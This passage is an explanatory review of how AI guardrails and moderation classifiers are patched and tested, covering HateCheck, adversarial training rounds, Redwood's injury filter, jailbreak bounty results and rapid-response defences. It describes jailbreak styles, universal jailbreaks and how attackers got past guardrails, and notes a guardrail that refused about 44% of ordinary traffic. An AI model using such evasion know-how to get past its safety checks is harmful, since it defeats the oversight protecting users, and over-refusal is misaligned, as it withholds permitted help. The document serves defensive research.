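A classifier such as the one in the Moderation API learns its annotators' rules only indirectly, from thousands of labelled examples, so OpenAI must retrain it whenever the rules change. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes a model that instead takes a developer's written policy along with the text to check, and reasons about how the policy applies before giving a verdict. OpenAI released two sizes of this model, which anyone can download and modify.

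With such a guardrail, a patch can be an edit to the policy. A developer who finds that it misses veiled threats could add a rule that an expression of concern counts as a threat if the sender seems to be using it to intimidate someone. The edit needs no training examples and takes effect immediately. OpenAI recommends this approach for new or changing harms and for developers with too few examples to train a classifier. But a written rule can also mask a failure. If the rule only describes messages containing "it would be a shame", the guardrail may catch those and still miss other veiled threats.

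In March 2026 OpenAI published ready-made policies for protecting teenagers. Its *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) notes that even experienced teams struggle to turn safety goals into precise rules. The rules they write can have gaps or block too much.

Some evidence suggests that the models can apply unfamiliar policies. In *CourtGuard* (2026), the smaller gpt-oss-safeguard model applied Wikipedia's vandalism policy with 90% accuracy, compared with 86% for the general model it was based on. But results were much worse with longer, more complicated policies. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested whether guardrails could identify which rules of a policy a conversation violated. The larger gpt-oss-safeguard model named exactly the right set in 38.6% of cases when the policy had about 16 independent rules, but in only 2.0% when it had about 29 rules,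 including exceptions and conditions. When the model judged one rule at a time, with the relevant parts of the policy already picked out, the figures were 46.5% and 42.3%.

Patches tend to complicate a policy in this way. The rule on veiled threats, for example, soon needs an exception for sincere worry. Judging each rule separately helps, but it takes many more calls to the model. Exact agreement is also a stricter standard than most guardrails need, since a developer may only want to know whether a message breaks any rule.

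An edit can also have unintended effects. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (Weng, Feng and Xie, 2026) tested four small general-purpose models that judge whether an AI agent acted safely. Replacing a strict policy with a lenient one changed 32% to 71% of verdicts, almost all in the expected direction. But rewording a policy without changing its meaning also changed up to 9.1% of verdicts, beyond those that change when the same prompt is rerun. For three of the four models, moving the exceptions to a section at the front was the most disruptive change. For a larger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, rewording changed no more verdicts than rerunning the same prompt did. The study did not include gpt-oss-safeguard, but a developer who edits a policy should still retest messages that the edit shouldn't affect.

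One case in *Jev-Guard* (2026), a system that checks agents' actions against editable policies, illustrates both problems. The system has one output for policy compliance and another for safety. The researchers cut a policy's data retention limit from 90 days to 30. For an action that was now forbidden, the safety output correctly changed to "unsafe", but the compliance output remained "compliant". When the data was kept for only 14 days, which both versions of the policy allowed, the safety output was "unsafe" before and after the edit. Someone who checked only the safety output for the forbidden action would have thought that the edit worked.

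OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) says that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of high-quality labelled samples can still perform better than gpt-oss-safeguard, and that training one may be worthwhile for more complex risks. On an internal test that applied several policies at once, the larger gpt-oss-safeguard model got every label right for 46.3% of texts, compared with 52.2% for Safety Reasoner, the internal tool that OpenAI based it on. Reasoning about every message also takes considerable time and computing power.

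OpenAI therefore combines the two approaches. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a fast classifier first checks whether a conversation concerns biological and chemical risks or cybersecurity. If it does, a reasoning model similar to gpt-oss-safeguard decides whether to block the response. In such a system, editing the reasoning model's policy affects only the texts that the fast classifier forwards. If the classifier forwarded 20% of veiled threats and the reasoning model caught 95% of those, the system would catch 19%, and even a perfect policy could raise this only to 20%. To catch the other 80%, the developer would have to patch the fast classifier, most likely with more labelled examples.

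## Training a hate speech detector on its own test suite

A developer who needs labelled examples of a missed harm may find expert-written ones in a test suite. The 21 texts with "all immigrants" that OpenAI's classifier misclassified came from HateCheck, a suite that Röttger and colleagues released in 2021 to show where hate speech detectors fail and to help developers build better ones. Training a detector on HateCheck will almost certainly improve its HateCheck score, but it is less clear that the detector will also get better at detecting hate speech in general.

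HateCheck contains 3,728 short texts, each testing one of 29 functions. A function is a specific thing a detector should get right, such as flagging a threat phrased as something that ought to happen, or passing a post that quotes hate speech to condemn it. Röttger and colleagues chose the functions partly by interviewing 21 employees of organisations that work on online hate. This is another example of schema completion, with experts listing the subgroups in advance. Many of the texts come from templates such as "I find all … disgusting", filled in with one of seven groups: women, trans people, gay people, Black people, disabled people, Muslims and immigrants.

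Luz de Araujo and Roth (2022), in *Checking HATECHECK*, list the functions in 11 classes. Their list gives these totals:

| Class | Functions | Hateful texts | Harmless texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Derogation | 4 | 560 | 0 |
| Threats | 2 | 273 | 0 |
| Slurs | 3 | 144 | 111 |
| Profanity | 2 | 140 | 100 |
| Hate expressed through a pronoun | 2 | 273 | 0 |
| Negation | 2 | 140 | 133 |
| Hate phrased as a question or opinion | 2 | 273 | 0 |
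| Altered spelling | 5 | 760 | 0 |
| Neutral or positive remarks about a group | 2 | 0 | 315 |
| Replies that condemn hate | 2 | 0 | 314 |
| Abuse of other targets | 3 | 0 | 192 |

The harmless texts are designed to share words with the hateful ones, and the remarks about groups show when a detector wrongly flags identity terms. But eight of the 11 classes contain only one label; for example, every text with altered spelling is hateful. This does little harm in a test, but a detector trained on the suite can learn the wrong patterns from it.

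Other test suites use the same design. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) covers ten languages with up to 27 functions each. It leaves out reclaimed slurs and harmless words that look like slurs, because most of these languages have no direct equivalents. Another suite tests whether detectors catch hate expressed with emoji.

### Inoculation by fine-tuning

In *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, Liu and colleagues started with a model trained on an ordinary dataset and a challenge set, which is a collection of cases built to expose a weakness. To find out why the model failed on the challenge set, they trained it further on a small part of that set, then tested it on new cases from both datasets. They distinguished three outcomes:

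1. The model catches up on the challenge set and keeps its score on the original test. The original training data probably lacked such cases.
2. Neither score changes. The model itself is probably unable to handle such cases.
3. The score on the original test falls. The two datasets conflict in some way, for example because they contain different accidental patterns.

Most of the experiments used models that judge whether one sentence follows from another. Adding the empty phrase "and true is true" to the second sentence lowered the accuracy of two such models. After training on 100 altered examples, less than 0.03% of the size of the original training set, one of them recovered over 90% of the lost accuracy and still did well on the original test. Misspelled words remained a problem after training, even for a version of the model that also processed words letter by letter. On sentence pairs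 that involved numbers, one model fully recovered with 100 examples and the other with 750, but both became substantially worse on the original test.

The method can miss failures because its training and test examples share a pattern. All the altered pairs in the "and true is true" experiment contain that phrase. A model could catch up by learning to ignore it and still fail on sentences containing "and water is wet". The original test would not detect this, since ordinary sentences contain neither phrase. The developer would see the first outcome and might conclude that a few examples had repaired the model, when it had only learned to ignore one phrase.

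The number pairs show how easily a model can pass a test by using a shortcut. Liu and colleagues doubted that a model could learn to reason about numbers from as few as 50 examples, so they looked more closely and found that three simple rules classified over 80% of the pairs correctly. For example, 35% of the pairs had "more than" or "less than" in the second sentence, and 95% of those were labeled "neutral". In this case, the lower score on the original test was a warning sign.

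Models can also use position as a shortcut. One challenge set for reading comprehension adds a misleading sentence to the end of each passage. Training on 400 examples closed more than 60% of the gap for one model, but its performance on the original questions dropped by 7%. Liu and colleagues suspect that the model relied on the misleading sentence always being last, since earlier work had found that models trained on this set learned to ignore the last sentence.

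To check for the shortcut, Chen and Tanrikulu (2024), in *Improving QA Model Performance with Cartographic Inoculation*, built a version of this challenge set with the sentences in each passage shuffled, so that ignoring the last one no longer helps. Similarly, if all the veiled threats in a patch end by mentioning a relative, some of the test messages should begin that way instead.

In *Is My Model Using the Right Evidence?*, Gupta, Bhat and colleagues (2021) tested a model that judged claims about tables from Wikipedia. The model ignored relevant rows and relied too much on how a claim was phrased. Inoculating it by training on altered examples did not fix these weaknesses and made the model worse overall.

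### Holding out parts of HateCheck

Luz de Araujo and Roth dealt with the blind spot by leaving whole kinds of hate speech out of the patch. They started with BERT, the language model behind the CivilComments classifiers, and trained detectors on two collections of tweets. One had 24,783 tweets, of which 5.8% were hateful, and the other had 99,996, of which 5.0% were hateful. They then trained each detector further on roughly half of HateCheck, or about 1,800 texts, without any tweets. They chose these texts in four ways:

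- At random, so that every function and identity group appeared in both training and testing.
- With one identity group left out for testing. They repeated this for each of the seven groups.
- With one function left out, repeated for all 29 functions.
- With one whole class left out, repeated for all 11 classes.

The paper plots the accuracies without printing their values, but it gives the p-values, which are the probabilities of seeing a difference at least as large if the additional training had no effect.

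| Tested on | Change after training on HateCheck | p, smaller tweet set | p, larger tweet set |
|---|---|---|---|
| New texts, all functions covered | Higher accuracy | < .001 | < .001 |
| Identity group left out | Higher accuracy | < .001 | < .001 |
| Function left out | Higher accuracy | < .001 | < .001 |
| Class left out | Slightly lower accuracy | .723 | .174 |
| Ordinary tweets from the same collection | Lower F1 | < .001 | < .001 |

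The detectors improved on new texts of the kinds they had trained on, which is unsurprising because many of these texts come from the same templates as the training texts. A detector trained only on HateCheck did about as well on these texts as the two that had trained on tweets first, but it did far worse on ordinary tweets. A high score on HateCheck after such training is therefore poor evidence that a detector can recognise hate speech in real posts.

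Accuracy rose more for identity groups left out of training than for functions left out. This may be because HateCheck uses the same templates to produce the texts for every group. A detector that has learned to flag "I find all … disgusting" for six groups only has to recognise the seventh as a group, whereas a new function usually requires it to handle a new kind of sentence.

The gain on left-out functions is harder to interpret. The detectors may have learned something general about hate speech, but they may also have learned which label goes with which class. A detector trained on four kinds of altered spelling, all of them hateful, can get the fifth right by treating any odd spelling as a sign of hate. A detector that could recognise each text's class, and gave every left-out function the more common label in the rest of its class, would be right on 2,960 of the 3,728 texts (79%) using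 the class alone. This shortcut does not work when the whole class is missing from training, and the detectors did not improve in that case.

The detectors' results on ordinary tweets were modest even before the additional training. The macro F1, which averages the F1 for hateful and harmless tweets, was 69.70% on the smaller collection and 71.73% on the larger one. Together with the published overall accuracies, these figures imply an F1 of only about 45% and 47% for hateful tweets. Training on HateCheck lowered the macro F1 in both cases, and it also lowered each detector's score on the other collection.

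Although 69% of HateCheck is hateful, a general tendency to flag more text does not explain all the errors. Luz de Araujo and Roth weighted the two labels to offset their unequal numbers, and some of the errors were hateful tweets that the detectors missed. One hateful tweet with an anti-gay slur was given a 98% probability of being hateful before the additional training and 0.2% afterwards. This is an extreme case, because Luz de Araujo and Roth picked out the tweets whose scores changed most, and they could not always explain the change.

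One of the clearer cases was a harmless tweet asking for a scholarship, typed with spaces between the letters. The detector gave it a 98.5% probability of being harmless before the additional training and 1.4% afterwards. HateCheck has 173 texts with spaces between letters, to test whether a detector still recognizes hate disguised this way. Since all of them are hateful, the detector probably learned that the spacing itself is a sign of hate. Including a few harmless texts with the same spacing in the training might have prevented this.

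Threats caused a similar error. Every threat in HateCheck targets a protected group and is therefore hateful. After training on HateCheck, a detector also applied the hateful label to a tweet in which a woman boasted about shooting people, although the tweet targeted no protected group. A general safety classifier might be right to flag that tweet as violent, but it was a false positive under this dataset's definition of hate speech.

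Another example suggests that the training taught the detectors something useful. The predicted probability that a tweet calling men disgusting was hateful rose from 21% to 98% after the additional training, and the tweet was labeled hateful. HateCheck doesn't cover men, so Luz de Araujo and Roth see this as evidence that the detectors can apply what they learned to new groups. However, the suite contains many sentences calling other groups disgusting, so only the target group was new to the detectors.

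The detectors improved even on groups and functions they had not trained on, so the training did more than mask the failures. But it did not repair the detectors, because they got worse on ordinary tweets. A developer who tested them only on new HateCheck texts would have seen a large improvement and missed the decline on ordinary tweets.

### Mixing ordinary examples back in

The detectors may have lost accuracy on tweets because the last stage of their training contained none. Luz de Araujo and Roth (2023), in *Cross-functional Analysis of Generalisation in Behavioural Learning*, tested this on three other tasks: judging the sentiment of film reviews, deciding whether two questions mean the same, and finding the answer to a question in a passage. Each task has its own test suite, and the patches were much larger, with 35,000 to 103,000 training cases.

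BERT models trained on the ordinary data and then on the suite alone got worse at all three tasks. Accuracy fell from 91.7% to 82.3% on sentiment and from 91.3% to 89.4% on question pairs. In reading comprehension, the share of exactly correct answers fell from 84.6% to 3.8%, yet the published scores imply that the reading comprehension model passed about 90% of the suite's tests on average.

The collapse came from invariance tests, which Luz de Araujo and Roth had suggested in 2022 as a possible remedy for errors like the one with the scholarship tweet. These tests make a change that shouldn't matter, such as adding a typo, and check that the model's answer stays the same. They don't check whether the answer is correct, so a model can pass by giving the same useless answer every time. Some reading models answered both invariance tests and ordinary questions with the first word of the passage,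 a full stop or nothing, while getting nearly all the tests with a fixed correct answer right.

A guardrail could fail in the same way if a developer patches it only with pairs of messages that should get the same verdict, because it can satisfy every pair by labeling every message harmless. The developer can prevent this by also including the correct label for each pair.

Mixing the ordinary data back into the last stage of training largely solved the problem. Accuracy was then 90.8% on sentiment and 91.8% on question pairs, and 83.4% of the reading answers were exactly correct. The next table shows how far the gains on the suites extended in this setup. It uses a combined score, 2TS/(T + S), where T is the average pass rate on the test suite and S is the score on the ordinary test set. The combined score is high only when T and S are both high.

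| Task | Before the patch | Functions covered | Function left out | Class left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 72.9 | 93.9 | 90.0 | 80.4 |
| Question pairs | 74.7 | 94.3 | 79.2 | 75.9 |
| Reading comprehension | 67.6 | 89.8 | 68.2 | 63.5 |

The combined score rose by about 20 points on every task for covered functions. For left-out classes, it rose by 7.4 points on sentiment and 1.2 on question pairs, but fell by 4.1 on reading comprehension. The ordinary scores had hardly changed, so most of these differences come from the test suite scores. Mixing in ordinary data preserved the models' existing abilities but did not reliably make the patch work on new kinds of cases.

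Sometimes a patch made models worse at a closely related kind of case. In the suite for question pairs, one function contains pairs that mean the same, such as "Is Natalie dating Sophia?" and "Is Sophia dating Natalie?". Another uses nearly identical templates for pairs that differ in meaning, such as "Is Matthew lying to Nicole?" and "Is Nicole lying to Matthew?". Models trained on one of these functions tended to apply its label to the other, and did worse on that other function than models trained on neither.

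The training method mattered less than the choice of data. Luz de Araujo and Roth compared eight methods, including plain training, stronger regularisation and Group DRO with each function as a group. With ordinary data in the last stage, the best method had an average combined score of 79.2 across all tasks and types of held-out cases, compared with 78.8 for plain training, 76.9 for Group DRO and 71.7 before the patch. When training used the mixture from the start, several group-based methods did much worse, possibly because they treated all the ordinary data as one of as many as 54 groups.

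Training only the last layer on the suite also prevented the collapse in reading comprehension. The model still got 84.1% of the ordinary answers exactly right, but its combined score for covered functions was only 76.1, well below the 89.8 that plain training reached with mixed data. Restricting training to the last layer limits both the damage to other behaviour and how much of the failure it can fix.

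The pair concluded that developers should not train on such test suites for now. Their follow-up did not include hate speech, so it doesn't show how well mixing would have worked for the HateCheck detectors. Mixing would probably have prevented much of the loss on ordinary tweets, but it would have helped with the scholarship tweet only if the tweets contained enough harmless texts with spaces between the letters.

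A guardrail built on a large language model might generalise better than BERT to kinds of hate speech that the patch leaves out. But HateCheck has been public for years, so a newer model may already have been trained on its texts, which would make even the left-out classes a weaker test. A developer could repeat the experiment by leaving out one class at a time and adding newly written texts for each class.

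### Specification overfitting

The HateCheck detectors passed new HateCheck texts, so they had not overfitted in the usual sense of doing well on training examples and poorly on new ones from the same source. *Specification Overfitting in Artificial Intelligence* (Roth, Luz de Araujo and colleagues, 2024) therefore introduced a separate term, specification overfitting, for when a developer improves a system on one specification and it gets worse at its main task or on other specifications. A specification is a dataset or metric that stands in for a broader requirement such as fairness or robustness.

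A patch for one hidden failure subgroup could also create another without changing the average score on the main task. To detect this, Roth and colleagues recommend looking at several specifications and at subgroups of the ordinary test data.

They also reviewed 74 influential papers from 2018 to mid-2023 that measured such additional properties. Sixty-two tried to improve the property they measured, and 48 examined how this affected other metrics. Fifty-nine gave no advice on how developers should use the results, and only one gave a concrete recommendation for using a specification to build a better system overall.

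Regulation could make the problem more common. The European Union's AI Act relies on technical standards to determine whether a system meets its requirements. According to Roth and colleagues, the Act assumes that every requirement has a metric that measures it accurately, and that adapting a system to pass will not harm its overall performance. A company whose system fails a required test has a reason to train it on similar cases, but the Act gives no guidance on how to do this without making the system worse in other ways.

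## Rounds of adversarial examples for hateful emoji and injury text

Instead of relying on a fixed test suite, developers can have people write messages that the current classifier gets wrong, retrain it on those messages, and repeat. *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety* (2019) did this with an offensive-message classifier, using three rounds of 1,000 examples. Messages written to beat the classifier contained fewer words from a list of offensive terms than messages collected in the usual way.

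Two later projects used such rounds, one to try to fix a type of failure its researchers already knew about and the other to try to remove nearly all failures of any kind.

### A named blind spot

*HATEMOJI* (Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) studies hate speech that uses emoji. It introduces HatemojiCheck, a test suite modeled on HateCheck. The suite's 3,930 short statements cover seven uses of emoji, such as replacing a threatening verb, replacing the name of a group, or adding a hostile face to a neutral sentence. Of the statements, 1,804 are small edits of the other 2,126. An edit may aim the statement at an unprotected target such as accountants, make its sentiment friendly, remove the emoji, or replace the emoji with words.

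Existing systems did badly. Google Jigsaw's Perspective API, a widely used moderation service, classified 68.9% of the statements correctly. Two BERT detectors, trained on the same tweet collections that Luz de Araujo and Roth used, reached 57.8% and 55.2%. Since 67.5% of the statements are hateful, flagging everything would have beaten both detectors and nearly matched Perspective. BERT by default turns emoji into an "unknown" symbol, so these detectors could not tell one emoji from another, and a patch to their last layer could not have fixed that. The best existing system, a newer language model called DeBERTa trained on a large amount of text-only hate speech, reached 77.9%.

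Perspective caught 98% of the hateful statements when they were written in words, but only 14% of the same statements when an emoji replaced the name of the group. When emoji replaced two parts of the sentence, it caught none of the 288 statements.

To patch the DeBERTa detector, ten trained annotators entered sentences with emoji that they hoped it would misclassify, in three rounds of one week each. Two other annotators checked each label. The annotators then wrote a partner for each sentence, changing either the emoji or a few words so that the correct label flipped. The team used 80% of the resulting 5,912 sentences for training and the rest for choosing and testing models.

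| Detector | New emoji sentences, F1 | HatemojiCheck, accuracy | Text-only hate, F1 | HateCheck, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the emoji rounds | 49.0% | 77.9% | 84.7% | 95.6% |
| After round 1 | 76.9% | 87.9% | 83.7% | 96.1% |
| After round 2 | 76.2% | 86.7% | 84.2% | 95.5% |
| After round 3 | 75.5% | 87.1% | 84.4% | 96.6% |

Nearly all of the improvement came from the first round, which supplied about 1,600 training sentences. By the third round, the annotators had moved from replacing words with emoji to irony and mockery, which the suite's simple statements hardly test. But the score on new emoji sentences from all three rounds also stayed flat. Training on the later examples apparently did little to improve the detector on other sentences by the same annotators.

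The gain on HatemojiCheck is fairly good evidence of a repair, because the people who wrote the training sentences had not worked on that test suite. Before the patch, the detector was 21.7 points less accurate on the original emoji statements than on the versions without emoji. After the third round, the gap was 3.3 points.

Like OpenAI's early classifier, the detector still treated the mention of a group as a sign of hate. The suite includes neutral sentences without emoji, such as "My new manager is" followed by a member of one of the groups. The detector passed only 45% of these after the first round and 43% after the second, compared with 35% for Perspective.

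### Why the emoji patch kept its old competence

The HateCheck detectors got worse on ordinary tweets after a final training stage that contained no tweets. Kirk and colleagues instead retrained on all their data each time: 468,928 entries from 11 older datasets, four earlier rounds of adversarial text, and the new emoji sentences.

They also chose each new detector partly for how well it kept its old abilities. After every round they trained eight candidates, which differed in the underlying language model and in whether each new sentence counted 1, 5, 10 or 100 times. Each candidate's score gave equal weight to accuracy on the current round and accuracy on all earlier rounds. The winner after the first round counted each emoji sentence 100 times, giving 1,595 sentences the weight of 159,500. Such a heavy patch could easily have damaged the detector's handling of plain text, but a candidate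 with that damage would have scored poorly.

The minimally changed pairs probably helped too. For example, a sentence about women might end with a hostile emoji in the hateful version and a friendly one in the harmless version. A classifier that flags every mention of women, or every emoji, gets the harmless version wrong. OpenAI's templates lacked this kind of contrast.

Kirk and colleagues did not train a version without the pairs, so we don't know how much the pairs contributed. *DARWIN* (2026) comes closer to such a test. It trains a guardrail against an automated attacker that disguises both harmful and harmless prompts. When the researchers left the harmless prompts undisguised in training, the share of harmless prompts the guardrail allowed fell from 80% to 59% in a test for excessive blocking, and from 98.8% to 81.5% for ordinary questions. The guardrail also caught more harmful prompts,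 perhaps only because it had become more likely to block any prompt.

### A filter for near-zero failure

In a more ambitious project, *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, built a classifier to filter a language model that continues stories. Given three sentences, the model writes a fourth, which the classifier should reject if it introduces an injury to a person or animal. Anything at least as bad as a bruise counts, including illness and death. People can describe injuries in thousands of ways, so a list of functions like HatemojiCheck's would miss most of them.

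A story generator can discard a rejected sentence and write another, so false positives matter little. The team measured their effect by asking people to compare filtered and unfiltered continuations. A 50% preference for the filtered ones would mean that filtering did no harm. The team then chose the lowest threshold at which this rate stayed above 48% with 95% confidence. This threshold was about 0.002, so the classifier rejected any sentence it gave at least a 0.2% chance of describing an injury. It wrongly rejected about a quarter of harmless continuations, yet people still preferred the filtered text between 49% and 50% of the time.

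Few guardrails could use such a threshold. In the worked example with 99,000 harmless messages, it would produce almost 25,000 false flags instead of 990.

The first classifier learned from 166,210 labelled story excerpts. Three rounds of adversarial examples followed:

1. Contractors wrote 1,492 training examples by hand.
2. A language model paraphrased the successful ones, which added 12,514.
3. Contractors rewrote excerpts with a tool that highlighted influential words and suggested replacements, which added 4,904.

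The team trained each new classifier on the same total number of excerpts, substituting adversarial examples for ordinary ones. Contractors then attacked all four classifiers without being told which one they faced on a given day.

| Measure | First classifier | Final classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Injuries missed in a random sample | 2 of 2,447 | 2 of 2,447 |
| False positive rate | 25.5% | 24.5% |
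| Failures per 100,000 accepted continuations | 3.0 | 2.2 |
| Time to find a new failure, with the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Time to find a new failure, without the tool | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |

Performance on ordinary inputs did not drop, and the time to the next failure roughly doubled. The final classifier correctly classified most of the examples written against earlier versions. Examples that fooled it fooled the earlier versions nearly as often, so most of its remaining failures were old ones that training had not removed.

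The random sample of 100,033 labelled excerpts was too small to reveal an improvement. The best and worst of the four classifiers differed by one missed injury, and the 95% intervals for the failure rate were 0 to 7.0 per 100,000 for the first classifier and 0 to 5.6 for the final one. Distinguishing a rate of 3 per 100,000 from a rate of 1.5 would take roughly a million labelled excerpts per classifier. The team estimated that labelling 30,000 excerpts, enough to find about one failure, would cost $10,000. A contractor with the tool could find a failure for about $8.

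### Redwood's second assessment

The team later said that its first announcement had been too positive and that it regretted giving a misleading impression of its progress. The team had wanted a classifier that, as far as anyone could tell, never let an injury through. But random samples still contained failures, and the adversarial rounds had not measurably reduced the failure rate.

Blatant failures also remained. After publication, one of the researchers used the rewriting tool for about 40 minutes and produced a continuation in which a character's eyes explode and he dies instantly. The classifier gave it a 0.10% chance of describing an injury, below even the very strict threshold.

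A follow-up check found that, at an ordinary threshold of 0.5, the final classifier labelled more than 99% of the tool-assisted examples in the validation set harmless, although most of them described injuries. The team concluded that its small model had failed to learn the adversarial examples. Training may have raised many scores just enough to cross a threshold of 0.002, while the classifier still rated the texts almost certainly harmless.

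The team also suspected that much of the measured gain was masking, meaning that the classifier may have learned to recognise telltale signs of the contractors' rewriting and score text higher when they appeared. It blamed several choices in its procedure. Asking contractors to push the score as low as possible led them to borderline cases in which an injury was only implied. The team had updated the classifier only once while collecting examples with the tool, so contractors could repeat a simple tactic that worked. Smaller batches and more frequent retraining might have forced them to find other tactics.

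### Accuracy on a suite and the effort to find a failure

The two projects' measures are related. If each attempt takes t minutes and succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the average time to a success is t/p, so if that time doubles, half as many attempts are succeeding. Kirk and colleagues recorded the success rate. In the first emoji round, more than 60% of the annotators' sentences fooled the detector. The share fell by 24 points after the first retraining and by one more point after the second. The annotators therefore needed about 1.6 attempts per success at first and about 2.7 after the two retrainings, a somewhat smaller increase than Redwood's.

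Such a fall could also mean that the annotators were getting tired. *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* (2021) controlled for this. Workers tried to fool a language model in 20 rounds of 550 examples. Their success rate fell when the researchers updated the model between rounds and stayed roughly constant when they didn't, which suggests that retraining caused the fall.

The effort an attacker needs to fool a patched classifier is better evidence of repair than results on a fixed test suite, because a failure that was only masked is easy to find again. If the patch only taught the classifier the wording of known veiled threats, an attacker can reword a threat and succeed about as quickly as before. A fixed suite can miss this, especially if its texts resemble those in the patch.

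In *RvB* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), one program attacks a guardrail and another adds rules to it after each round. The original guardrail blocked 96% of sampled prompts from a public benchmark but none of the attacker's. After four rounds, it blocked 99% of the benchmark prompts and 45% of the attacker's new ones, and a successful attack took 11.09 turns on average instead of 1.50. The benchmark score was already too high to reflect much of this improvement, and its score did not show that more than half of the new attacks still succeeded. *EvoHarmBench* (2026), which repeatedly rewrites harmful messages to get them past moderation models, found that success typically rises fast in the first few rewrites, which a test with a single attempt per message would miss.

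But the effort attackers need to find a failure is informative only if they search well. The false positive rate has to stay fixed here too, as it nearly did at Redwood. The attackers should also be different people from those whose examples trained the classifier. Redwood used contractors with the same tool for both, so the doubling may partly reflect the classifier's familiarity with their style. The measure also ignores severity, so an implied death in the past counts as much as exploding eyes. The time to the next failure also doesn't show how often that failure occurs in ordinary traffic.

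Kirk and colleagues have the stronger case for a repair, even though they used the weaker kind of measure. Their claim was narrow, different people wrote the suite and the patch, and the suite showed which individual sentences still failed, including the neutral one about a new manager. Redwood's doubling is harder to interpret, and it adds little protection in absolute terms because a determined person needs only another quarter of an hour.

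### Repeated rounds on recent guardrails

Automated attackers now make it practical to retrain far more often than Redwood did. In *DARWIN*, a guardrail trained against an attacker that kept changing averaged 95.0% recall on nine benchmarks, compared with 89.6% for one trained on a fixed set of examples from the final, strongest attacker. On kinds of attack excluded from training, the attacker's success rate fell from 54% against an early version of the guardrail to 26% against the last. This is better evidence of repair than improvement on familiar attacks would be.

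Training only against the newest attacker can reopen old weaknesses, so *FORK* (Man, Shang and colleagues, 2026) keeps every earlier attacker available as an opponent while revising a guardrail for AI agents. It also pairs each harmful goal with a harmless one in the same setting, much as the emoji annotators did with sentences. On 677 scenarios not used in the revisions, attacks that adapted to the guardrail's messages succeeded 14.1% of the time, compared with 78.4% without a guardrail and 55.0% with the best alternative. The agents still completed more than 85% of harmless tasks when no attacker was present.

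Anthropic measured human effort on a much larger scale for *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), inviting 405 people to look for universal jailbreaks, methods that get a guarded model to answer most of a set of dangerous questions. Participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours, but the guardrail refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, so its resistance was little evidence of what a usable system could achieve.

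*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports effort and refusals together for four later systems. They count an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it gets answers to more than five of eight target questions, each with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts | Per 1,000 attempts | Real traffic refused |
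|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 13 | 695,000 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Judges answers together with questions | 2 | 226,000 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Adds a cheap first check | 5 | 569,000 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Production version | 1 | 198,000 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The discovery rate fell by almost three quarters without a rise in refusals. But a single discovery in 198,000 attempts is compatible with a true rate from about 0.0001 to 0.028 per thousand, which includes the previous generation's rate. The systems also differed in design and in the model they protected, so the table can't isolate the effect of added training examples.

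The one discovery against the production version took 30 of an estimated 1,736 hours of attempts. Results still depend heavily on who is searching. No participant in the bounty programme found a universal jailbreak for the third system in the table, but experts outside the programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) also uses expert time as a measure. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* reports a 40-fold increase in the time needed to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse between two models released six months apart, but AISI still found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested.

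## Guardrails updated from a handful of examples

Since AISI found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested, a developer should expect that someone will get past a guardrail after its release. It then matters how quickly the developer can fix the guardrail. The developer may learn of a new attack from a single report, but the emoji patch used about 1,600 training sentences in its first round and OpenAI's patch used 69,000. A language model can produce the additional training examples by writing variants of the few known ones.

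### From one example to a thousand

Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, tested this on six styles of jailbreak. Some hide a harmful request in a code or inside another task, and others lead up to it over several messages. The team supposed that a developer had seen only one successful attack in each style, and then proceeded as follows:

1. A language model summarises the strategy behind the example.
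2. It writes 1,000 new attacks that use the same strategy for other harmful goals.
3. The team mixes the attacks from all styles with an equal number of harmless user messages and fine-tunes the guardrail on them. The guardrail was Llama Guard 2, an open model from Meta.
4. The team resets the guardrail's threshold so that the system refuses about as many harmless messages as before.

The team then measured how often attacks still succeeded against three language models protected by the guardrail. The success rate fell by 99.6% on new attacks in the same six styles, and by 93.6% on a variant of each style that the guardrail had not seen, such as one using a different code.

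For comparison, the team built a filter from regular expressions, which are patterns of characters that a program searches for. A language model wrote a pattern for each attack and revised it until it matched that attack but none of a set of harmless messages. With one example per style, the filter also cut the success of familiar attacks more than 15-fold, but it lost far more of its effect on the unseen variants than the fine-tuned guardrail did. The patterns match only the characters in a text, so a small change in form often gets past them.

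With 1,000 generated variants per style, attacks succeeded about 1.3% of the time, averaged over familiar and unseen variants. When the team instead repeated the single example of each style until the training set was equally large, attacks succeeded 12% of the time. The amount of training was the same, so the improvement came from the variety of the examples. The choice of language model to write the variants mattered less. Replacing the weakest model with the strongest cut attack success by about 40%, but attack success did not fall steadily across the models in between.

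Some of the variants were no longer harmful. One was meant to ask for a bomb but instead asked how to build a device that warns the neighbours of an emergency. The guardrail learned to block it anyway, because it was written in the style of an attack. The harmless half of the training data contained ordinary user messages, not harmless requests in the six styles, so the guardrail could do well by treating the style itself as harmful. Blocking every text written in code may be acceptable, but some of the other styles resemble legitimate requests for help with fiction.

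Refusals of harmless messages rose only slightly, but the team measured them on WildChat, the collection of user messages that also supplied the harmless training examples. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that the guardrail may have partly adapted to that collection. The results are therefore good evidence that the patch works on new attacks of the same kind, but weaker evidence that it still allows similar harmless requests. The team also chose the unseen variants in advance, whereas real attackers would adapt to the patched guardrail.

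Peng and colleagues recommend this approach mainly where a single failure does little damage. If an attacker needs a long series of answers to cause harm, the developer has time to notice and respond, but a patch comes too late when one answer is enough.

### Noticing unfamiliar messages

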